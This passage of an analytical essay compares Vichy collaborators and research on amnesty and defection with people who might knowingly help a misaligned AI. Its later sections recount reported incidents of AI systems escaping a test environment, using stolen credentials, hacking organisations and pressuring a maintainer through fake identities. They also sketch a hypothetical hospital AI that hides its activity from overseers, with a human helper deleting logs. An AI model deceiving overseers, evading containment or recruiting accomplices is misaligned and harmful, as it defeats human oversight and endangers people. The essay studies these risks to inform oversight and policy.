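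Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled the test on a 1983 experiment about banning alcohol on campus, which had found a very large effect with only ten students in each group. In the new test, freedom to refuse made no significant difference to people's attitudes, but those who had argued against their own opinion ended up with different attitudes from those who had written a neutral essay.

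Dissonance might partly explain that second result. People may also persuade themselves while thinking up arguments, which would require no inner discomfort. In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to critics, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) write that studies in this field have often been too small, and they doubt that the essay method is reliable.

The evidence still supports the modest finding that people who act in support of a position can move towards it. That makes it plausible that months of raids changed how some miliciens saw the Resistance. But writing an essay is very different from beating a prisoner, which no laboratory could test. The prediction about free choice has held up badly. It would have been the most useful one here, because it implies that men who volunteered for raids should have hardened more than men whose chiefs forced them to go.

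To find self-justification in the historical record, we would need to know what a collaborator believed before and after his worst acts. Among the leaders, belief often came before those acts. Darnand's views had begun to shift by the spring of 1941, well before the Milice existed. Most of the evidence about ordinary members comes from after their arrest, which is too late to tell whether their views had changed.

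### Comrades and oaths

Soldiers often say that they fought for the men beside them more than for a cause. Collaborators had an extra reason to feel this way. Friends and relatives had rejected many of them, leaving them only the men in their unit, who faced the same danger and disgrace. In the south-west of France, many miliciens also served alongside relatives, so a man who deserted might leave his father or brother to explain where he had gone.

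Language probably strengthened the bond for foreigners in German service. A Dutch or French recruit who spoke little German depended on his compatriots for company and news, and often to understand his orders. The separation by language that Janz describes may have undermined the SS's claim to be one European army while bringing each national group closer together.

But groups can also leave together. Colonel Airaud tried to surrender the whole Tarbes Milice at once. A popular deserter could take ten others with him, just as a determined believer could keep ten waverers in a squad. So comradeship better explains why people in the same group made the same choice than which choice they made.

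It also fits the men in Berlin less well than their legend suggests. The SS had split up the miliciens, and the division had then lost most of its men in Pomerania, so few squads in April can have had many of the same men as in the previous autumn. Men who survive a battle together can become close within days, and some of the French may well have gone to Berlin because of friends they had made in March. But these friendships can't explain why they had joined the SS.

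Oaths are a related reason, since they also bind a person to others. SS recruits swore loyalty to Hitler personally, and Himmler promised the men of the LVF that they would not have to swear a new oath, which suggests that some of them took oaths seriously. But it is hard to find anyone who stayed only because he had sworn to, and Himmler himself tried to negotiate a surrender in the west while Hitler was still alive. The French in Berlin stopped fighting as a unit on the night of 1 May, a day after Hitler's death ended their obligation to him. By then they had almost nothing left to defend, so we can't tell whether the oath made any difference.

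### Rations, transfers and punishment

The legionnaires, drivers and sailors who made up about half of the Charlemagne division had no say when the German authorities transferred them to the SS. Some might have volunteered if asked, but their presence in the SS is not evidence that they had become more committed to Germany.

The miliciens' position was less clear-cut, because they could in principle refuse to enlist but their chiefs pressured them to do so. The men left over for Darnand's battalion in Italy were often too old or too young for the SS, which suggests that age and health mattered more than enthusiasm in determining who ended up there.

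A milicien who wanted to refuse had few alternatives. He was a foreigner in a police state, and if he went home he risked a firing squad. He depended on the Germans for food, as did the miliciens' wives, children and parents in the camps at Siessen and Heuberg. A man who walked away would leave his family in a German camp with nobody to speak up for them, so nobody had to threaten the families to make the men obey.

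In France, Milice chiefs had sent some members who refused armed service to work in Germany. A man who refused the SS at Ulm could probably expect factory labour at best. If he had joined the Milice in 1943 to avoid that work, he now had to choose between it and a German uniform. Choosing the uniform would count as escalation because it tied him more closely to a Germany that was losing, though he might have cared no more about Germany than he had the year before.

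A collaborator in German uniform risked death if he left. German military courts had thousands of Germany's own soldiers executed for desertion during the war. Frenchmen in the SS had also seen men sent to the Stutthof concentration camp, many for going absent or breaking other rules. Desertion was particularly risky for a foreigner, whose accent could give him away in any German village.

Compulsion explains why men stayed in uniform much better than it explains what they did while serving. A reluctant soldier can avoid notice, miss on purpose and surrender when he gets the chance. Gabriel Dumontier could lock up Roger Laffont, the butcher who refused the Milice's call-up, but couldn't make him fight. Torturing prisoners for information or tracking down Jews in hiding took initiative, which is hard to get from unwilling people.

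Krukenberg's offer in April 1945 seemed to remove the compulsion to fight, but soldiers' responses to it may not show everyone who had stayed because of that compulsion. A soldier who remembered what had happened to the men on the officers' lists six months earlier might have been too afraid to put his name down as unwilling. He would then have kept fighting out of fear, and we would count him among the believers.

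## Whether leniency brings committed fighters over

Gustav Krukenberg's offer of April 1945 is the closest thing to a test of leniency in the French record, but he made it only once, on one set of terms, to men who may not have trusted him. The other French cases, such as Pierre Pucheu's, are no easier to interpret. Researchers have since compared hundreds of political leaders, guerrillas and price-fixing firms that faced different prospects of punishment. These subjects were in very different positions from a milicien in 1944, but there were enough of them to show patterns that a handful of careers can't.

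### Leaders who lost the option of exile

Idi Amin, whose regime killed several hundred thousand Ugandans, fled when his enemies marched on the capital in 1979 and lived comfortably in Saudi Arabia until his death. Muammar Gaddafi of Libya faced a similar advance in 2011, and several countries offered him refuge, but he fought until rebels killed him. The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric thinks that Britain's 1998 arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, explains much of the difference. It was the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes.

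Krcmaric (2018) found in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about six times less likely to do so.

An earlier draft, *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014), uses data with one entry for each year that a leader held power, 5,257 from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. Krcmaric counted a leader as culpable once his state had deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians in a sustained campaign. The rate of exile hardly changed among other leaders, so a general decline in exile does not explain the change among culpable ones. Krcmaric also used the data to estimate the year in which culpable leaders' behaviour changed most, and it was 1997, the last year before Pinochet's arrest.

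The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because leaders rarely go into exile and a few cases could change the result a great deal. The draft's estimates are compatible with culpable leaders being anywhere from 1.5 to more than 40 times less likely to flee. The cause is uncertain too. Governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court in 1998, and Krcmaric's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018), a summary for general readers, treats both events as part of the turning point.

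Krcmaric also expected culpable leaders who couldn't flee to prolong their wars, but his evidence for this is weaker. The draft examines 94 conflicts between a government and a rebel group that began after 1997. At any given moment, a conflict was about half as likely to end if the leader was culpable. But before 1998, conflicts with culpable leaders were already about a fifth less likely to end. Both that earlier difference and the change between the two periods could be due to chance.

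Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, had reached the opposite conclusion in 2006 using a mathematical model of the court. In his model, states refuse asylum to a brutal leader when they know that he would then surrender to the court, so the court doesn't prolong any leader's rule. Krcmaric replies that this result holds only if sheltering such a leader has no downside for the host country. He also noted in 2014 that no head of state had ever surrendered voluntarily to an international tribunal.

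### Fighting on because any defeat is fatal

A leader may also prolong a war because a small defeat would ruin him as completely as a large one. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Suppose he counts execution as a loss of 100 and victory as no loss, and that fighting on gives him a 10 per cent chance of victory and otherwise ends in his execution. His average loss from fighting on is then 90. If he would lose only his office by settling now, and he counts that as a loss of 30, he does better to settle. If his enemies would execute him after a settlement too, he does better to keep fighting, however many soldiers die.

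Goemans (2000) tested the idea in *Fighting for Survival* by comparing wars according to the losing side's form of government. Leaders of mixed regimes, which are neither full democracies nor full dictatorships, were the only ones likely to face exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. Wars that these regimes were losing lasted longer than other wars and killed more soldiers on both sides.

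Goemans could not observe what the leaders expected, so he used the form of government as a proxy. Mixed regimes may fight long wars for other reasons, such as rivalry within the ruling group. Bennett (2001), in a review of Goemans's book *War and Punishment*, calls the theory rationalist, meaning that it assumes leaders weigh their own survival after the war. It is less useful for explaining a leader who would rather die than give in.

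Both researchers studied people whose refusal to give up could keep a war going. Joseph Darnand had no such power, because Germany would have fought on without him. The researchers' results therefore support the idea that people stay when leaving won't save them, but they don't show how much collaborators' fear of the purge prolonged the fighting in France.

### Radio messages to the Lord's Resistance Army

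The best-measured attempt to give fighters a way out took place in central Africa. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in 1988, became notorious for abducting children and making them fight. Uganda offered its members a blanket amnesty in 2000. Many were still afraid to go home, so two local radio stations began to broadcast appeals from parents and from former fighters who had returned safely. After 2008, when a military offensive had scattered the LRA across remote parts of three neighbouring countries, the United Nations and aid groups helped build and expand stations there.

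Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, asked whether the broadcasts brought people out and reduced the violence. According to their 2018 working paper of the same name, they divided the region into squares about 14 kilometres across and estimated how many minutes of these messages reached each square per day from 2008 to 2015. Hills block FM signals more or less at random, so two squares at the same distance from a station could receive very different amounts. The researchers also followed each square over time, which removed the effect of anything permanent about the place.

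The American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020) reports published estimates that the broadcasts prevented about 1,151 deaths and accounted for 297 of the 2,073 people who came back, or one in seven. The working paper had put the figures at more than 2,200 lives saved and 520 returnees. The totals evidently depend a lot on modelling choices, but both versions found that the messages worked.

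The fighters who stayed behind looted more, mainly for food, but attacks on civilians, clashes with soldiers and deaths all fell. We might have expected these to rise if the departure of reluctant members always left a more murderous group. However, the totals could have fallen because fewer fighters remained, even if each one became more violent, and the researchers could not count how many were left in each place.

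This is good evidence that a credible welcome can bring people home, but weaker evidence that it can win over committed fighters. Many of the returnees were captives, and others had fought only because the LRA had abducted them. These people needed a chance to escape more than they needed to change their minds. The returnees were also going home rather than joining the enemy. *Demobilization as Defection, and Other Thoughts on Blurring Categories in Conflict*, an essay on the campaign, points out that the messages asked rebels to surrender and give up on war, and that some people started calling this "defection" only in 2011.

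The study also does not isolate the effect of amnesty. The amnesty was already eight years old when the study period began. The stations usually broadcast both practical information and emotional appeals, so Armand and colleagues could not tell whether listeners responded because they had learned that they would be safe or because they missed their families. They also report finding no rigorous quantitative evaluation of any of the nearly 300 amnesties that governments granted in conflicts between 1946 and 2010.

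### Who left the Colombian guerrillas

Colombia is a more direct test of whether conviction makes people harder to win over. Its largest left-wing guerrilla groups, the FARC and the ELN, had been fighting the state since the 1960s. A member who wanted to leave could surrender to the government, which usually expected information in return for benefits. He could also join the right-wing paramilitaries, who fought the guerrillas and paid wages.

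*True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* (Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues, 2015) used a 2008 survey of former combatants to study who stayed loyal, who deserted and who switched sides. Of the former guerrillas surveyed, 506 had surrendered individually, 27 had switched to the paramilitaries, and 49 had left only because the army captured them. The researchers used the captured guerrillas to represent those who had stayed loyal.

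| Why the fighter had joined | Switching to the paramilitaries | Surrendering to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the group's ideology | About 85 per cent less likely | No clear difference |
| Economic need | 3.8 times as likely | No clear difference |
| Belief, in a unit that robbed peasants | More likely | More likely |
| Economic need, in a unit that robbed peasants | Less likely | Less likely |

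So fighters who joined from conviction seldom went over to the enemy, but they may have been almost as willing as others to stop fighting. That would fit the response to Krukenberg's offer, since the French SS men who accepted it stopped fighting but didn't help the Allies. It also suggests that more believers would accept an offer that asked them only to stop than one that asked them to fight their former comrades. The Colombian programme did ask for information, though, so surrender there often involved some betrayal.

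Even when they felt that the army was closing in, believers were less likely than others to switch sides, and no more or less likely to surrender. Under the same pressure, fighters who had joined out of need became more likely to switch.

These results rest on very few people. About 14 per cent of the whole group had joined from belief. If the 27 who switched had been typical, three or four of them would have been believers, but the estimate implies that about one was. The finding of "no clear difference" in surrender is also imprecise, because the data are compatible with believers being anywhere from a third as likely to twice as likely to surrender as everyone else.

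The finding about units that robbed peasants is even weaker. Only 6.5 per cent of respondents reported such robbery, and probably only about five of them were believers. The model estimates that disillusionment made these believers tens of thousands of times more likely to leave, a sign that it was based on almost no cases. It is still reasonable to think that a believer may leave when his own side betrays the cause, as happened with the miliciens who had served Vichy willingly but resigned when the Milice sent them to fight other Frenchmen.

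The captured fighters are also an imperfect stand-in for loyal fighters. Oppenheim and colleagues checked that the captured fighters had received military training as often as the others surveyed and had not all served in the same areas. But the most determined guerrillas may have died fighting, so the survey would have missed them.

### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities use leniency against cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. In August 1993 the US Department of Justice began granting automatic immunity to only the first member of a cartel to confess. The rule works by making each member afraid that another will confess first.

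Suppose a firm expects another 30 in profit from its cartel and would pay a fine of 100 if someone exposed it. It puts the chance that investigators will find the cartel on their own at 10 per cent. Keeping quiet is then worth about 20 and confessing is worth nothing, so it keeps quiet. If it starts to suspect that its partner will confess first, it has to weigh a loss of 100 against that gain of 20. It should confess once it thinks the chance that its partner will do so first is greater than one in six.

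Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found evidence consistent with such leniency both uncovering more cartels and discouraging new ones. Miller modeled how the number of discoveries should change and compared the predictions with all American cartel indictments and related reports over 20 years. If leniency helps investigators, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters firms, discoveries should later fall below their old level because fewer cartels are forming.

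Researchers can count only the cartels that investigators discover, and a policy may change how many cartels form as well as how many are discovered (Harrington and Chang 2009). A fall in discoveries could therefore mean that there were fewer cartels, or that the surviving ones had learned to hide better.

A firm is also a poor model for a believer, because it joins a cartel for money and can leave for money. The LRA's fighters mostly left one or two at a time, and Armand and colleagues found no sign that one person's departure led to others. But nobody had told the fighters that only the first to leave would be safe, so we don't know how they would have responded to that offer.

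### What makes a promise believable

President Charles Taylor of Liberia gave up power in 2003 in return for safe exile in Nigeria. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Human rights groups and Western governments then pressed Obasanjo to reverse this, and President George W. Bush refused to meet him until he did. Nigeria handed Taylor over in 2006, and a court sentenced him to fifty years in prison.

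Taylor's case resembles that of Pucheu, who came to North Africa on General Giraud's safe-conduct, except that the man who made the promise to Taylor was still in office. He broke it because keeping it had begun to hurt him and Taylor had nothing left to offer. Krcmaric points out that foreign governments can't solve this problem just by promising not to prosecute a leader, because the leader knows that they or their successors can change their minds once he has given up his army.

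One way to make a promise of leniency believable is a rule that leaves officials no choice. Under the American cartel programme, the first firm to apply knows the terms in advance and doesn't depend on a prosecutor's goodwill. The courts that will enforce the rule already exist and will still be there in ten years. The Free French had no such courts in 1943, and rebel armies and governments that might lose a war don't have them either.

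Fighters who have already surrendered can be more persuasive than a decree, because their former comrades may know them and can tell that they are still alive. Uganda's amnesty law did not reassure members of the Lord's Resistance Army by itself, so radio stations had returned fighters describe their health and freedom on air. In Colombia, Oppenheim and colleagues report, surrenders seem to have increased as people who had surrendered told former comrades that they were safe, though the army was also becoming more aggressive at the time.

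It also matters whom fighters surrender to. According to an article on Good Authority, a political science site, recent LRA escapees claimed they had preferred to surrender to American troops because they feared the Ugandan authorities. The same article finds that messages work best when they address particular commanders, for example through recordings from their relatives.

A government can't promise that neighbours will forgive, though. The LRA had forced many recruits to kill relatives or friends, and their home villages were often reluctant to take them back or give them work. The messages also worked better when cotton prices were high and worse when peanut prices were high, although the American Economic Association notes that the researchers couldn't determine why. Fighters seem to have considered how they would live after leaving as well as whether they would be punished.

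### The case against amnesty

Leniency may save lives by shortening a struggle, but it is unfair to the victims. A woman whose son died in a Milice cellar would have seen his torturer go free for changing sides in time. The Broker's *Today's dictators off to university or off to jail* argues that ending the violence as fast as possible should take precedence over trying a small number of people. This argument is persuasive while the killing continues, because delay means more deaths and trials can be held later, but it is less so if leniency leads to another conflict.

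Offering leniency to people who leave could encourage others to join by lowering the punishment they expect. Suppose a recruit expects a punishment of 100 if he serves until defeat. He is then told that it will be reduced to 20 if he leaves before then, and he thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of getting out in time. His expected punishment if his side loses falls from 100 to 44. A large gap between the punishments for staying and leaving may therefore encourage people to join at the start of a war, as well as to leave late in it.

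The evidence for this danger is suggestive. The dissertation *The Justice Dilemma* (Krcmaric, 2015) found that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. Krcmaric concludes that the same policy both deters atrocities and prolongs wars, because leaders who want to keep the option of exile have to avoid the crimes that would rule it out. If the figure is right, strict justice has probably saved far more people than it has killed. But the figure compares two periods, and wars, alliances and governments changed between them for many reasons besides the fear of trial. His finding about exile is stronger because he could compare culpable leaders with others in the same years.

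There is some evidence that firms in cartels abuse leniency. Spagnolo and Marvão warn in *Cartels and Leniency* that leniency can produce many convictions while weakening deterrence, because it lowers the penalty for those who confess. Marvão (2014), in *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*, found that firms with several offences received substantially larger reductions in their fines. This suggests that some had learned to exploit leniency, though they may just have had more to confess.

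### Deadlines, graded offers and excluded crimes

Governments have tried to keep the benefits of leniency while limiting these costs. The simplest method is a deadline. An offer that covers only past acts and closes after three months can't reward anyone who joins later, and it can have encouraged earlier recruits only if they expected it. It also gives waverers a reason to defect sooner. But a government still fighting after the deadline will want more defectors, so people may reasonably expect it to extend the offer. If it refuses, everyone who missed the deadline has one more reason to keep fighting. None of these studies tested a deadline on fighters, and the closest evidence is the American rule that only the first firm to confess is safe from prosecution.

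Colombia's history shows why people might wait for better terms. Some of the FARC's founders had received an amnesty after an earlier civil conflict. A 1997 law offered amnesty to guerrillas who had not committed crimes against humanity, which in Colombia included kidnapping and homicide. After a new president took office in 2002, another law extended the offer to paramilitaries. In 2005 a third law covered people whom the earlier ones had excluded, and limited their prison sentences to between five and eight years. Fighters whose crimes had excluded them from the 1997 amnesty could therefore get better terms by waiting.

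The 2005 law was also a graded offer, which reduced punishment without abolishing it. Commanders had to confess all their crimes, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that those who hid any would lose the benefit. This gave victims some punishment and an account of what had happened, which a blanket amnesty would not have done. Demobilisation of the paramilitaries peaked that year, but this is weak evidence that the law caused it, since whole units had been disbanding since 2003. Commanders made that decision for ordinary members, fewer than 4 per cent of whom left on their own before a deal. A graded offer to a few leaders may therefore bring over thousands of followers, including some who would rather have stayed.

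The third method is to exclude the worst crimes altogether. This preserves deterrence and spares victims from seeing a torturer go free, but it recreates Krcmaric's dilemma, because the people it excludes have the most reason to fight to the end. How much that matters depends on their power. Excluding a head of state may prolong a war, while a torturer who is excluded is one more man who won't surrender. In the south-west of France, a few dozen men seem to have done most of the Milice's torture. An offer that excluded them could still have given about 3,000 other members a way to leave, if they could convince the local Resistance that they weren't torturers.

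## What this suggests about people who have already helped an AI

A compromised helper is a person who has knowingly aided an AI against other humans and would face punishment or disgrace if this came out. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented case of anyone doing serious harm in this way. A case may have gone undetected or been sealed by a court, but nobody is publicly known to have been charged. Comparing compromised helpers with the Milice therefore means comparing hypothetical people with real ones, which can suggest what to look for but not how likely any of it is.

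### Who would count as a compromised helper

Many of the people who help an AI do something harmful would probably not know that they were doing so.

| Person | What they know | Compromised helper? |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing user | Nothing about the harm | No |
| Deceived person | That they are helping, but not the real purpose | No, unless they ignored obvious signs |
| Paid worker | The task, and sometimes the purpose | Only if they know or guess that it will hurt people |
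| Sympathiser | That they want more freedom or protection for AI systems | Not for holding or arguing for that view |
| Knowing accomplice | That the AI is acting against other people | Yes, and more deeply the graver the harm |

English law makes much the same distinction. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who knew nothing about the poison. Krook argues that someone who carries out one harmless-looking part of an AI's plan would also be an "innocent agent". But a person who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it could be guilty through wilful ignorance.

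Paid workers already face this problem. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands and other tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks on the site, with a median payment of $25 per worker. Software had posted 99 of them, possibly on a person's behalf. About one task in six looked abusive, for example involving impersonation or fake accounts. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including everyone who had posted through software, so workers, unlike the builder who poured concrete for the German coastal defences, couldn't tell who was hiring them.

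The most visible sympathisers so far are users of GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI removed from most ChatGPT accounts in August 2025. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 of their posts and found emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and dependence on the model for work in 13 per cent. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) finds that users also objected to how decisions to remove models were made and wanted a say in them.

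*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The worry is reasonable, but the users who objected were customers complaining to a company, which is lawful and hurts nobody.

### The nearest real cases

AI systems have broken into other people's computers without being told to, and apparently without willing human accomplices. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). That August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent had used fake identities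 to pressure a software maintainer into accepting its code, though nobody had told it to deceive people (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and the chatbot called this "very wise". Krook reports that the judge found the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. But Chail came up with the plan himself, so the chatbot was helping him rather than the other way round. In 2026 the Justice Department charged a Texas man over a firebomb attack on the home of an AI company's chief executive, but that attack was directed against the AI industry.

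People have put months of unpaid work into projects that a chatbot suggested. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes users who in 2025 published manifestos by their AI "personas", campaigned for AI rights and spread prompts that would produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some of the accounts also posted plans for replacing human civilisation, which the essay treats as silly. It is often hard to tell from such posts whether the user or the chatbot was leading. The posts show devotion but very little willingness to hurt anyone else.

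Future helpers might serve a human who uses AI to seize power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives its team's guesses at the chance that a chief executive will become dictator this way, which range from 2 to 20 per cent if the AIs themselves don't take over first. These helpers would not strictly be compromised helpers, because they would be serving a person. But they would resemble the Milice more closely than an AI's helpers would, since a human leader could offer them posts, pay and protection much as Darnand did.

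### The argument and the French evidence

The argument for expecting a committed core among an AI's helpers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some people would knowingly help an AI against other people.
2. Some of what they did could not be undone.
3. Exposure would bring them severe punishment.
4. So some of them would keep helping even as the AI's prospects fell.

Some people would probably help an AI, but we can't use the French rate to estimate how many. About six in a thousand French people were collaborationists at some point, when joining was legal and often brought a wage or an exemption from forced labour. Without those advantages, the rate could be far lower and still matter. If one person in 100,000 were willing, an AI that talked to ten million people would have a hundred possible helpers.

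Experiments show that some people are willing to do small favours for machines. *It was Tragic* (2025) cites a study in which people who liked robots were more likely to obey a robot's request not to be switched off. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), some participants said a chatbot's display of sadness made them want to help it. These favours took almost no effort and harmed nobody, so they are weak evidence about whether people would commit crimes for an AI. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues think that employees of AI companies might help a misaligned system for a reward, under threat, out of sincere belief, or because it had deceived them. The French recruits had a similar mixture of motives.

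Some acts of help would be irreversible, such as those that cause a death. But much of the help could be reversed, for example by cancelling an access permission that someone had wrongly granted. In those cases, the helper's position depends less on the damage than on whether other people would forgive the helper.

The premise about punishment is too weak, because the threat of punishment keeps people from leaving only if those who leave are punished too. In France, that was true mainly of local chiefs and known torturers. A person compromised by helping an AI in a country with working courts would usually have less to fear from coming forward than a milicien did, because they would not face a mob or firing squad. But the decision depends on what the helper believes, and someone who has never spoken to a lawyer may expect the worst.

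Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A helper who can't expect forgiveness may still stop and say nothing, like the miliciens who slipped away on the road from Toulouse. The argument also needs to assume that some helpers could neither hide nor trust any offer of forgiveness. With that assumption, it implies that some helpers would stay loyal, though probably only a few. It doesn't show that they would become more dangerous. It also doesn't account for people like the French SS men who refused to leave combat in April 1945, for whom conviction or comrades may have mattered more than fear.

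### What would be different about an AI's helpers

An AI would have no army or territory of its own, at least at first. It would therefore lack much of the power to force people to stay that kept miliciens in German uniform, and more helpers should be able to leave. But it also could not offer frightened helpers a refuge like Sigmaringen, so they would have to stay where investigators could find them.

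An AI's helpers might each work alone and not know one another, whereas the Milice grew out of older organisations whose members had been friends and relatives for years. Helpers working alone would not face pressure from comrades or have chiefs who locked up reluctant members. But they also could not leave with a group, or hear from a former comrade that it was safe to come out. A user attached to the AI might feel towards it what a soldier feels towards his squad, and loneliness would then make leaving harder.

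Secrecy may be the most important difference between the miliciens and people who have helped an AI. People in a French provincial town knew who the miliciens were, whereas someone who had helped an AI might have a normal job and friends who suspected nothing. He could stop quietly and keep his old life. But he also has a reason to do further harm, because keeping the secret may require him to destroy evidence or let someone else take the blame. Being compromised by past acts did not explain why miliciens tortured prisoners, but it could explain a cover-up quite well.

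An AI might also hold detailed records of what its helpers did. Krook notes that courts can use chat logs as evidence and can order people to preserve them. A helper who knows about the records can't count on hiding, and he may fear that the AI will expose him if he leaves. But the records could also help him by proving that he was deceived, or that he stopped on a particular day. The miliciens who told courts in 1945 that they had only attended meetings often had no such record to prove it.

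Someone who knowingly steals or injures commits an ordinary crime, even if the idea came from an AI. The law is less certain when the AI acted beyond anyone's instructions. Tucker reports that some legal experts see a very high barrier to criminal charges over the 2026 hacks, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break in. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the main US hacking law to "AI agent operators". A worker who only partly knew what he was involved in can't easily predict what would happen to him if he confessed now or next year.

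Finally, a better model or a failed attempt to shut it down could raise an AI's chances again, whereas Germany's hardly rose after early 1943. This gives a helper a reason to wait even if he thinks the AI will probably lose. Suppose a helper is in the same position as the collaborator in the earlier model, who counts defecting as a loss of 40 and staying as a loss of 100 if his side is defeated, and who defects once he puts its chance of winning below a third. The helper puts the AI's chance at 25 per cent, but expects news next month that will move it to either 50 per cent or zero, with equal probability.

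- If he defects now, his average loss is 55.
- If he waits, stays after good news and defects after bad news, it is 40.
- If the offer of leniency expires before the news arrives, so that defecting then costs 100, waiting costs him 70.

If the AI might still recover, someone who has helped it will wait while an offer to defectors stays open, but will defect now if they believe the offer will expire. A deadline matters less once the AI has plainly lost.

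### Predictions that could be wrong

The French case suggests five predictions about how an AI's human helpers would behave as it lost.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Most helpers drop away | Most stay active after a clear setback |
| Those who remain have done the gravest things or hold the strongest convictions | Those who remain resemble those who left |
| Harm per helper may rise late | It stays level or falls as the group shrinks |
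| Threats without a way out harden the core | Harsher threats to everyone make the most compromised leave sooner |
| A believable exit works best before the first serious crime | Offers bring in serious offenders as readily as minor ones |

The best-supported prediction is that most helpers would drop away. Most miliciens in the south-west did not answer the June 1944 call-up, and an AI's helpers would have fewer people forcing them to stay. But a secret helper can stop without anyone noticing, so investigators would tend to find those who continued and might conclude that helpers rarely leave.

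The claim about who remains is less certain, because chance and access would matter too. Which Frenchmen reached Berlin depended on Soviet artillery and whether the lorries had room. Similarly, the last person still helping an AI might be able to do so only because their employer had not yet changed the passwords.

When some helpers leave, total harm can fall even if those who remain each do more. If 100 helpers each do one unit of harm, and 80 leave while the other 20 each do three, the total drops from 100 to 60. We would therefore need to measure both total harm and harm per helper. In the Milice, new police powers probably increased the violence more than hardened attitudes did, so the access that remaining helpers have may be a better warning sign than their opinions. Deaths fell as Lord's Resistance Army fighters came home, which is a reason to let reluctant helpers leave even if those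 who remain might be worse.

The evidence that threats of punishment make the most loyal people more committed comes mainly from heads of state who lost the option of exile. Ordinary members of the Milice kept leaving after Pierre Pucheu was executed. It is therefore more plausible that threats would have this effect on the few AI helpers who know they would face the harshest sentences than on the rest.

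Nobody has tested the last prediction by making the same offer to people before and after their first serious crime. It rests mostly on reasoning about the choice they face, and it has exceptions, such as Jean Darvoy, who changed sides despite a bad record.

Researchers could check all five without waiting for an AI to recruit anyone, by studying spies whose handlers hold evidence against them and officials who have taken bribes. Their position is closer to a lone compromised helper's than a uniformed milicien's was. Researchers could compare when these people confessed, what they had done by then and what the authorities had offered them.

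### One invented case

Imagine Nora looks after the computer systems of a hospital group that uses an AI to plan treatments. In March she discovers that the AI is hiding some of its activity from the hospital. She has come to trust it, so she says nothing and leaves in place an access permission she should have removed. In September the hidden activity contributes to a patient's death, and Nora deletes the log entries that would have shown investigators why. In October the hospital begins to shut the system down.

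Nora could carry on out of habit, leaving the permission alone and keeping quiet as she has since March. She would be escalating if she deleted more records or let a colleague take the blame. She might do that just to protect herself, even if she no longer cared whether the AI survived.

Resigning would end her part in it, but the permission would remain and the hospital would learn nothing. Fleeing abroad would help even less, because the AI has no territory where she would be safe and her sudden departure would draw attention. To defect, she would have to tell the hospital or the authorities what she knows. Ideally, she would also hand over any surviving records.

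To illustrate how much the September death changes her choice, suppose she always sees a 30 per cent chance that someone will find out if she says nothing.

| | March | After the death |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if someone finds out | 50 | 90 |
| Average loss from silence | 15 | 27 |
| Loss from reporting without leniency | 20 | 80 |
| Leniency needed to make reporting better | More than 5 | More than 53 |

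In March, a promise that she would keep her job might be enough to get her to report. Better monitoring could also work without any leniency, because she would report once she thought the chance of discovery was above 40 per cent. After the death, that threshold rises to 89 per cent. The hospital could probably have solved the problem with a decent reporting procedure in March, but by October it would need to involve a prosecutor.

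### What the law offers a helper who comes forward

No law seems to offer leniency specifically to people who have helped an AI. A person like Nora would have to rely on whistleblower laws and the general rules about confession and cooperation, and she might not qualify under either.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people's jobs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Nora works for a hospital, so the California law doesn't protect her. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers far more workers, including those who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. But whistleblowers remain liable for earlier offences that weren't necessary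 to reveal the breach. The directive would protect Nora from being fired for reporting the AI, but she could still be prosecuted for deleting the evidence.

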